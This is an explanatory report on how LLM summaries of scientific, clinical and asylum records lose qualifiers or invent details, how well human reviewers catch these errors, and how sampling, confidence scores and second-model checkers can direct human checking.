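Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested summaries more generally, with five models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Crowd workers who didn't know which summaries were written by humans ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source text, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. Someone who judges a summary by how well it reads could therefore choose a less faithful one.

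Some results are more favourable to the models. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a test on a consensus statement about knee rehabilitation, but notes that its small sample doesn't show the models and experts are equivalent.

Most current models probably still overstate claims, but the 2025 percentages are out of date. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a related error in models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. When asked whether anyone had studied a research question, models cited earlier papers and often said these had nearly answered it. On questions from newly accepted papers, 34 of 43 such descriptions were wrong because the cited studies differed from the question in several important respects, such as the setting or the outcome measured.

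### Summarising a summary

A news article may summarise a press release that summarises an abstract, and a chatbot may then summarise the article. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studies chains like this using a design borrowed from research on human culture, in which each participant sees only the previous participant's version.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used this design with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and marked 26 details in it. They told the model to pass on the important parts, gave its output to a fresh copy with the same instruction, and continued for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains.

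On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) reached the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived, and sums of money usually did. About half of the hedges were gone after one retelling and about three quarters after two. Percentages and durations, which in a clinical paper give the share of patients who benefited and the length of the follow-up, lasted only one to three retellings.

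The study used one story for this test, and asking for "the important parts" encourages the model to leave things out. But anyone who requests a summary is asking for more or less the same thing.

A second experiment started from ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. On a 0-to-10 scale of confidence, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Repeated retelling made the tentative versions bolder and the overconfident ones milder, until a reader could hardly tell them apart. A guideline writer needs to know which findings are solid, so losing that distinction may be as harmful as exaggeration. Human readers rated the final texts as more credible than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them.

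Belem and colleagues ran shorter chains of five paraphrases. With scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first paraphrase. With radiology sentences, the change accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate news stories into another language and back up to 100 times. One story began with a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story said that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, it said that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it. The number 50,000 stayed in the story while what it referred to changed, so checking that the figures in a summary also appear in the source would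 have missed the error. Translation through French did much less damage. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current ones would probably do better.

A reworded claim is much harder to trace than a copied protein label, because the label usually keeps its wording and a curator can search for the other copies.

### What a lost qualifier does to a review or guideline

One of the abstracts in the 2025 study reported a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. A weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. In Llama 3.3's summary, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group.

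That sentence mentions the patients but omits the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on weight. A guideline panel that relied on it would not know whether dulaglutide had worked better than another drug or only better than a placebo. The panel might recommend years of treatment based on six months of evidence. Someone might also choose the drug for a patient who mainly needed to lose weight.

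Leaving out the subgroup that a study covered can be worse. Suppose a trial includes only people with severe asthma, and a new drug cuts their yearly risk of hospital admission from 20% to 15%. The summary reads, "The drug reduces admissions in people with asthma." A health service with 10,000 asthma patients, of whom 2,000 have severe disease, might expect 500 fewer admissions a year from treating them all. If the drug helps only severe cases, there will be 100 fewer admissions, and 8,000 patients will take the drug without benefit.

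When summaries omit follow-up times, compatible results can look contradictory in a literature review. Suppose a diet reduces weight by 6 kg after twelve weeks in one trial and by 2 kg after two years in another. A reviewer who sees only "6 kg" and "2 kg" might call the evidence inconsistent, or average the two and report 4 kg, which neither trial found. Either way, the reviewer would miss the most useful conclusion, that people may regain much of the weight.

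Reviewers who extract data from the full papers avoid this, but busy clinicians often can't read them. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) describe a newsletter in which an LLM summarises trial abstracts for doctors in general internal medicine. They note that more than 100 randomised trials appear every day. Without a machine summary, doctors would often have no summary, so it makes sense to ask how to make machine summaries safer.

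### Tested remedies

The easiest suggested fix is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0 it picks the most likely word every time. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Mohamed and colleagues also found that a temperature close to 0 kept facts stable in a chain of translations through French. But when Belem and colleagues set it to 0, changes in certainty became 9 to 20% more common, and most of the additional changes made claims more certain. The three studies used different models and measured different errors, so a low temperature isn't a dependable fix.

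More specific instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty, the share of rewrites in the news task that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common. That balance would help an analyst averaging over thousands of summaries more than a doctor reading one.

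Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers make their models report results in the past tense. They didn't test this, and the change would almost automatically lower their measure of how broad claims are. In their follow-up study, though, readers took past-tense claims more narrowly, which gives the suggestion some independent support.

Another approach replaces free prose with fixed fields, such as the population, dose, comparison, follow-up time and effect size. An empty field for follow-up time is easier to notice than a missing phrase in a fluent paragraph. The nearest test is in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), where models answered set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers, while two smaller models made 2 and 7. With only 75 answers, the true error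 rate behind a perfect score could still be as high as about 4%, and the study did not compare the answers with ordinary summaries of the same papers.

*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system that interviews a writer, stores the content in a fixed structure and answers other people's questions from it. The structure didn't properly separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the system's answers presented all three with equal confidence.

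Linking each claim to its source lets a reader check the claim but doesn't make it accurate. In Zyskind's study, the models cited the papers they misdescribed. The models did better with a separate step in which they compared the research question with each cited paper, using the full text where possible. In one set of questions, they rejected 120 of their 138 wrong descriptions this way and kept 230 of the 245 correct ones.

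Zyskind then built answers from a template that gave the model's separate verdict first and explained what the closest paper had left unanswered. The share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that clearly described an unstudied question as unstudied rose from 8% to 95%. Part of this gain comes from the template putting the verdict in the opening line. But across six systems, when the models stated their verdict first and then wrote freely, the share of clear answers rose only from 52% to 63%, compared with 92% for the template. The freely written part still made the question sound partly settled.

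The same check could work for ordinary summaries, by asking whether the source supports each sentence for those patients, at that dose and over that period. It would need an extra model call for each source and would still miss some errors. In Zyskind's test, 18 of the 138 wrong descriptions passed. A reader who sees both a link and a passed check may also be less inclined to open the paper.

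## Hospital summaries: what clinicians catch when they check

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for the family doctor and anyone else who treats the patient later. It covers the diagnosis, treatment, medicines and next steps. Some hospitals now use LLMs to draft these summaries from the patient's electronic record, and a doctor edits the draft and signs it.

In principle, hospital summaries get much closer supervision than the output of most screening programs or labelling models. A trained person, often one who has treated the patient, sees every draft before signing it. But this protects the patient only if that person notices the errors.

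### Invented details and wrong abbreviations

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to one of two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from templates as usual. For the other group, an open model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which clinicians checked before signing. The results cover 117 of the children, 58 of them with LLM drafts. The table shows what happened to two kinds of error the model made.

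| Error in the draft | Total | Fixed by clinicians | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Clinicians removed 82% of the unsupported additions but corrected only 27% of the wrong abbreviations. This gap is too large to be due to chance, unless a few clinicians or a few repeated abbreviations account for most of the errors.

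The gap probably arises because a wrongly expanded abbreviation has a source in the record, while an invented symptom does not. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A doctor who looks for the source of "multiple sclerosis" will find "MS" in the expected place in the notes. Some wrong expansions are easier to spot. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a test in African primary care, a model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

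Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians fix names, doses and test details, but also turn long paragraphs into bullet lists and move the patient's history under the right heading. A hospital that measures supervision by counting edits will therefore include some that correct nothing.

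The trial's assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. This is reassuring, but only 58 of the records were LLM-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could be as high as about 5%. The trial also took place at a single hospital and didn't follow the children's health afterwards.

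### A summary of 5.8% of the notes

Doctors have much more to check after a longer hospital stay than after an emergency visit, which is short and leaves a short record. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated Epic's IP Insights, a commercial tool that summarises patient records within the hospital's existing records software. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries across seven hospitals and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

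The team built a detector to count invented details. It split each summary into small units of content and judged each one. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about 7 of the 60 units in an average summary.

Doctors who checked the detector's verdicts on 295 units disagreed with nine of them, or about 3%. The true rate of invented details would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all nine were inventions the detector had missed. The 295 units came from only five summaries, so the real uncertainty is wider than this range. The rate also counts a wrong date and an invented allergy equally.

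Other studies have found much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from LLM-written clinical notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts sentences, the other counts smaller units, and the tools and tasks were different. A hospital therefore can't assume a low rate for one product applies to another.

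Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so using only 5.8% of them loses less information than it might seem to. How much is lost depends on how the software chooses the notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool, based on GPT-4, that read only discharge summaries and the notes of emergency and outpatient doctors. Its limit for input and output together was 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. If a patient's repeated falls were recorded only in a nurse's notes, the tool's summary would have left them out. A doctor who checked every sentence of that summary against the record would find all the false ones but still not learn about the falls.

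The summaries also often changed in meaning when the tool regenerated them. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so what a doctor learns about a patient may depend on when the tool produced the summary.

In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians said they felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science treats this low figure as a sign of distrust, but it could equally be a cause for concern, since the summaries had several unsupported details each.

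### How long checking takes

Clinicians often cannot check a summary against the full record. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* notes that one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*, or 206,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take nearly 14 hours.

In practice, doctors spend minutes or seconds on each note. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a test at a South Korean hospital in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for the same 50 cases, first by hand and then by editing an LLM's drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. A doctor can read a short note in 32 seconds but has little time left to compare it with anything else.

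Judges still rated the edited notes higher than the handwritten ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, the edited notes averaged 4.38 for correctness and the handwritten ones 4.20, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. For completeness, the edited notes averaged 4.23 and the handwritten ones 4.03, but the unedited drafts averaged 4.34. The physicians had apparently removed some useful details while editing.

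*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital that measured both time and quality. Seventeen eye doctors and trainees wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Eight edited LLM drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists who didn't know which method had produced each document scored it from 0 to 10.

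| Method | Discharge summaries | Referral letters |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor edits LLM draft | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Doctor alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| LLM draft, unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Doctors and the machine together did better than either alone, which is good evidence that the doctors did more than approve drafts. The advantage over doctors alone was statistically significant for referral letters, but for summaries it was not significant in the main analysis. Only one specialist scored each case, and the specialists often guessed correctly which method had produced a document. The hospital's eye department had also helped develop the tool.

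Editing a draft summary took about 59 seconds less than writing one from scratch, but editing a draft referral letter took about 53 seconds longer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the net saving would be about six seconds per patient. Takayama and colleagues suggest that doctors had more to rewrite in referral letters because their style varies more.

Studies of other medical documents also find that editing can use up the time saved. *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* (Yesil, 2026) cites a brain MRI study in which AI assistance cut the initial reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but doctors then spent longer editing the draft conclusion. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that, in replying to patients, messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each. An unnoticed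 error would probably also do the most harm in these messages.

Drafts may still make the work less tiring. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 hospital discharges in which doctors used the LLM's text in 57% of their final notes. TechTarget reports that burnout improved but the time spent did not. Less mental effort benefits doctors, but we would also expect it if they were checking less carefully, and a burnout questionnaire can't show whether they were.

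### Evidence for automation bias

Automation bias means approving a machine's mistake that an unaided check would have caught. A missed error alone doesn't prove it, because doctors also overlook mistakes in text that people wrote. Proving it requires comparing doctors who see the machine's draft with similar doctors who work without it.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study at NYU Langone Health, comes closest to such a comparison for hospital summaries. It covered 100 general medicine admissions, each with one account of the hospital stay by a physician and another by an LLM. Residents (doctors in training) edited both versions to meet the same standard. They made over 20% fewer edits to the LLM's versions, even though these were 25% longer.

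Senior doctors then rated the two kinds of edited summary equal in overall quality and found the LLM-based ones more complete. But they also found more confabulations in them, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of the confabulations were minor, such as awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The study calls this the first evidence that LLM drafts may lead doctors who are short of time to make more documentation errors.

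Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* says that the result raised concerns about automation bias, but the LLM's drafts may have started with more errors. If residents catch 80% of errors in any draft, an LLM draft with ten errors will have two left after editing and a physician's draft with five will have one, even though the residents were equally careful with both. The ratings of the edited versions don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by planting the same errors in both kinds of draft.

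The NYU and Kyoto results are compatible, because drafts can raise the average quality of summaries while also increasing one kind of error. A draft can remind a tired doctor to mention the follow-up appointment but also contain a wrong sequence of events. The Kyoto doctors also worked on simulated patients in a trial that timed them, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift.

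Clinicians' summaries also contain errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, clinicians noted 12 inaccuracies in summaries by other clinicians and 11 in those by AI. One of the 11 was a statement that a doctor had raised a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Doctors often raise the dose because of worsening control, so a reader would have no cause to question the statement.

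### When errors are easiest to miss

Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. If invented content appears in 1.47% of sentences and the errors occur independently, about three in four 20-sentence notes would contain none. The clinicians in that evaluation rated 44% of the inventions as significant, meaning they could affect a diagnosis or treatment, so about one note in eight would contain a significant one. A doctor who signs without reading might sign a dozen drafts before one caused a problem. Improving the model would make this worse in one respect, because readers would have even less reason to expect the remaining errors.

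Time pressure has a similar effect. Reading a draft takes seconds, while tracing one doubtful sentence to its source in a long record can take minutes. A doctor with ten patients to discharge before noon will reasonably trace only the sentences that look wrong.

Clinicians catch fewer errors when a summary is written fluently. A hurried doctor's note may have gaps or odd phrasing where the writer was unsure, but an LLM can write an unsupported sentence as smoothly as a correct one. Being sceptical of AI doesn't necessarily help. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people reading AI summaries alongside user reviews. Participants ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them first. These participants were choosing between opinions, not checking facts against a record, so the result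 applies only loosely to doctors.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because the summary contains no sentence for a clinician to question. They are also common. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) reports that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits left out relevant information, 42% contained invented content and 10% misstated something. GPT-4 is now an old model, but omissions also outnumbered inventions in the evaluation of 12,999 sentences, 3.45% to 1.47%.

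The doctor who treated the patient has the best chance of noticing an omission because they may remember what is missing, although their memory is a less independent check than it seems. A colleague who takes over on the day of discharge has only the draft and the record.

### Checking from memory

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a wrong summary changes what people remember. Participants watched a 25-second animation of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The junction had a stop sign in half the versions and a yield sign in the rest.

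SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study in which people read a summary of a clip one or two days after watching it, then answered 12 questions with two possible answers each. Of the 328 people in the analysis, those whose summary named the correct sign got the question about it right 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those whose summary named the wrong sign. Nearly everyone (96.6%) still remembered whether the scene took place by day or night.

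This effect is large and fits decades of research. In *The history of an idea*, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe the misinformation effect, in which people who receive misleading information after an event often report it as their own memory.

The gap between the groups doesn't measure only the harm from the misleading summary, because everyone read a summary and the accurate one contained the answer. If 70% of people would have remembered the sign without any summary, the accurate version helped by about 14 percentage points and the misleading one hurt by about 25. With roughly 160 people in the group, 44.8% is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, although SmarterArticles describes it as worse than one. Some participants may also have remembered the sign correctly but trusted the written account more than their own memory.

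The researchers had swapped the signs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an LLM's own errors have this effect. They separately asked two models for 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. They didn't test whether reading such a summary would make people forget the collision.

Other experiments gave less clear results. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes one in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. A chatbot that worked false details into a conversation had a clearer effect. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate account of a domestic violence incident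 and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in such a report could distort what people remembered, according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Actively reviewing the report gave partial protection.

The people in Sim's experiment couldn't rewatch the clip before answering, but a doctor can open the record. The 45% figure is therefore largely irrelevant to a doctor who looks up the dose in the prescription chart. It applies much better to a doctor who relies on memory and signs the draft if it feels right. Much of the checking is probably of this second kind, because records are long and doctors spend little time on each draft. In those checks, the treating doctor's memory is no longer independent of the draft, because the doctor has just read it.

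Labelling the text as AI-written may not help either. Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, reports that the effect was no weaker when participants knew the summary was AI-generated, and that it didn't depend on how much they trusted AI.

### From signed note to research data

Once a doctor has signed a summary, other people treat it as the doctor's own account. The next hospital team copies from it, billing staff translate its diagnoses into standard codes, and researchers analyse both the text and the codes.

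Once doctors edit a discharge summary, the LLM's contribution can be hard to see. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a Dutch academic hospital in which doctors copied the LLM's text in 58.5% of admissions. The team could trace that text in only 29.1% of the final discharge letters. Where copied text could not be traced, doctors had presumably deleted it or rewritten it beyond recognition. Rewriting may correct an error or just restate it in the doctor's own words.

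The next reader of a summary may be another LLM. The earlier Epic tool used discharge summaries as one of its three sources, so a false detail from one admission could enter the summary of the next, much as a wrong function spreads between protein records. Signed discharge summaries are written confidently, and Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, quoted by HIT Consultant (2026), says current systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default".

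Even a few uncorrected errors can matter for research on a rare condition. Suppose a hospital group has records for 200,000 patients, and 100 of them have a rare disease that shares its abbreviation with a common, harmless finding. The abbreviation appears in 10,000 other records, and an LLM wrongly expands it to the rare disease in 2% of them, or 200. If clinicians correct 27% of these mistakes, as in the paediatric trial, 146 remain. A researcher who searches the summaries will count 246 cases instead of 100.

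The error would also be differential if only some hospitals used LLM drafts. The disease would seem more common at those hospitals and would seem to have spread in the year they adopted the software.

Hospitals also analyse the summaries to check their own work. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, used LLMs for this because reviewing the text by hand is slow. A monitor given only the finished summary could detect a missing section but would miss a wrong diagnosis that seemed plausible.

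A human-coded sample can fail in the same way. If coders label 500 of the summaries, they will see the rare disease named in a document signed by a doctor and mark it as present. Their labels will match the software's, so the correction will subtract nothing. To discover the mistake, they would have to check the original notes, where the abbreviation has not been expanded.

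## Deciding what people should still check

People have to choose which outputs to check, because hospitals cannot send doctors back to the original notes for every patient, and a review team that reads everything its filter discarded gains nothing from the filter. Every way of choosing takes staff time and misses some kinds of error.

### Reading a sample of the discards

In the example with 10,000 records, the filter discarded 9,410, of which 5 were relevant. Suppose the review team reads 300 of the discards at random and finds nothing relevant. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number checked, which here is 1%. That would be 94 of the discarded records, almost as many as the 95 relevant ones the filter kept. This result is therefore consistent with a sensitivity from 50% to 100%.

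To rule out six or more misses, the team would have to read about 3,700 discards without finding any. That sample covers 39% of the discards, so each missed record has a 61% chance of being outside it, and six missed records would all be outside it only about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). But if there were five misses, the sample would probably include at least one. The team would recover the studies it found but still not know how many others remained.

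At 20 seconds per abstract, checking 300 takes less than two hours, checking 3,700 takes about 20 hours, and reading all 9,410 would take about 52 hours. A small sample is worth reading because it can show that a filter has wrongly excluded hundreds of relevant records, although it can't confirm that the filter has excluded almost none.

A team can test sensitivity with less work by using studies it already knows are relevant, perhaps from an older review. It leaves them among the search results and counts how many the filter keeps, so nobody has to read the discards. If the filter keeps 38 of 40, its sensitivity is about 95%, with an interval of 83 to 99%. This may be an overestimate, because well-known studies may be easier to recognise than obscure ones. The team also can't use the same studies to write the filter's instructions.

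### 41,742 excluded articles

In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) checked samples of the articles that GPT-4 recommended excluding from an updated review of research on American opioid policies. In a trial on 950 articles, they checked 150 of the recommended exclusions and found one mistake. They then changed the instructions slightly and ran GPT-4 on the whole database of 43,480 articles. It recommended excluding 41,742 of them (96%). Two people checked a random sample of 100 of these exclusions and found no mistakes.

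The team had decided in advance to accept a false exclusion rate of up to 10%. The audit's estimate was 0%, with an interval reaching about 4%. The paper's abstract gives 417 as the number of articles that "were incorrectly excluded", but this is 1% of 41,742 rather than a count of mistakes anyone found. The team's estimate was "fewer than 1%".

These rates are shares of the discarded articles, so they look much more reassuring than they are. When people read the articles that GPT-4 had kept, they found 608 worth taking further. If 4% of the discards were also relevant, GPT-4 would have lost about 1,670 articles, nearly three quarters of the relevant total. Even if it had lost only 417, that would be about two fifths of the relevant articles.

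Almost any filter would have met the 10% limit. If GPT-4 lost no relevant articles, the 608 relevant ones were 1.4% of the database, so a program that discarded articles at random would have had a false exclusion rate of 1.4%. GPT-4 certainly did better than chance, because 35% of the articles it kept were relevant, but how much better is unknown. A limit on the share of relevant articles lost would have been more useful, though the team would have needed many more checks to enforce it.

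Rubinstein and colleagues think the method suited their review because nearly every article was irrelevant and people could read all the ones GPT-4 kept. They estimate it saved about 30 working days. They say the error rate may be less acceptable for a systematic review with a meta-analysis of every eligible study. That seems right, and there is more reason for caution than a reader would gather from their percentages.

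### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has audited an LLM in live use. The LLM writes a short summary of each claimant's interview for the caseworker who decides the claim. The interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more.

In a 2024 pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring early in any wider rollout. When the rollout came in April 2026, arrangements for evaluating the tool were still "being set out", according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026).

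Most of what followed became public through Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of the 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45 failed, leaving 19 that did neither.

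The failure rate was therefore 22%, with an interval of about 17 to 28% if the sample was random. Specialists reviewed 56 of the failed or flagged summaries a second time, and 30 failed again. Those 30 are 15% of the sample, with an interval of about 11 to 20%. Open Rights Group calls both figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

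The pilot and the live audit used different tests, so the figures don't prove that the tool got worse. A live summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score how well it covers the most important facts, but a low score for coverage can't fail a summary by itself, whereas the pilot removed summaries for missing information. The live failure rate may therefore understate serious omissions, although specialists could still fail a summary with serious omissions by judging it not useful.

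An audit's precision depends almost entirely on how many items people check, not on their share of the total, so 0.3% is less of a problem than it sounds. A random sample of 203 summaries would give nearly the same margin of error for a total of 7,000 as for 70,000. The greater problem is the unchecked summaries. If there were 70,000 summaries in total, caseworkers received roughly 10,000 to 15,000 that specialists would have failed. The 70,000 is estimated from the number of cases the Home Office handles each month, and the true number may be lower.

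Caseworkers could catch some of these errors because, according to Norris, they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. But *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) states that they don't have to check the summary against the transcript. In the pilot, the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. A caseworker can report a bad summary to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

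In the pilot, caseworkers with a summary got through transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. Knowing the outline of a story might also make the full transcript quicker to read, and the pilot didn't separate the two explanations. The caseworkers interviewed said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, and a sample of decisions showed no difference in quality. But people aren't good judges of what has influenced them, and the sample was small.

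Claimants are the people most likely to notice a missing fact. They can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary. In a second answer with the same title, Norris wrote that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that three barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group advised that keeping claimants uninformed is probably unlawful. Showing claimants the summaries would add translation costs and some delay, but no other check would be as good at finding omissions.

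It is unclear what happened to the claims whose summaries failed. The tool stayed in use, and the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit. The official borders inspector is considering an inspection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

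### Sending doubtful items to people

Many models can give a confidence score with each answer, so people can check only the answers with low scores. Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts, gets 500 wrong and gives 1,500 a low score. If 350 of the errors are among those 1,500, people can correct 70% of the errors by checking 15% of the texts. The other 150 errors remain in the 8,500 unchecked texts.

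Checking only the items a model is uncertain about works well only if errors are concentrated among them. In the opioid review's trial run, GPT-4 rated its own confidence as low, medium or high, and the team checked 50 exclusions at each level. The one mistake was rated medium confidence, so a team that checked only low-confidence exclusions would have missed it. As Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge, the samples were too small to show whether confidence was related to accuracy. The enzyme model's confidence was higher for its wrong prediction about YciO than for the other two predictions tested.

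Confidence can also become less informative on new material. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained detectors to find false claims that two models had both accepted. On familiar kinds of data, the best detector ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time, and a simpler score based on confidence did so 77% of the time. On new datasets, performance fell to 64–66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

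A team can guard against this by reserving some checks for items the model is confident about. In the example, a random sample of 200 of the 8,500 confident labels would contain three or four errors on average. These would show that confident errors exist, but would be too few to measure how they differ between groups.

### Using a second model as the checker

A team can also run a second model and send every disagreement to a person. This is cheap, but it misses the mistakes that both models make. Gorbett and colleagues give the rate at which two models accept the same false claim:

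shared error rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and its checker accepts 10%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 50. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the checker accepts 5 of these and rejects the other 45. With a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, the checker accepts about 21 and rejects the other 29. In the worst case, it accepts all 50.

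Using a checker from a different family of models, as people often recommend, helped very little when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity in two ways. With the first, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the shared error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the shared error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker is usually a better choice than one from a different family.

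Better models don't remove the problem, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked their shared mistakes as correct, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A team that uses a model to estimate an error rate therefore still needs some human labels.

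Taking a vote among several models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote discards a correct answer that only one or two models gave. If people read every question on which the models disagreed, they would have a chance to pick that answer. How much they would have to read depends on how often the models disagree, which could be very often with 15 of them.

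Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without human labels. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. Suppose that on 100 pairs, both models accept the same 10 false claims, and in 6 of those cases both also accept the true opposite. The contradictions reveal 6 shared errors and leave 4 hidden. A review team could ask whether a study meets the criteria and, separately, whether it fails them, though this would not catch a model that consistently misunderstands a criterion.

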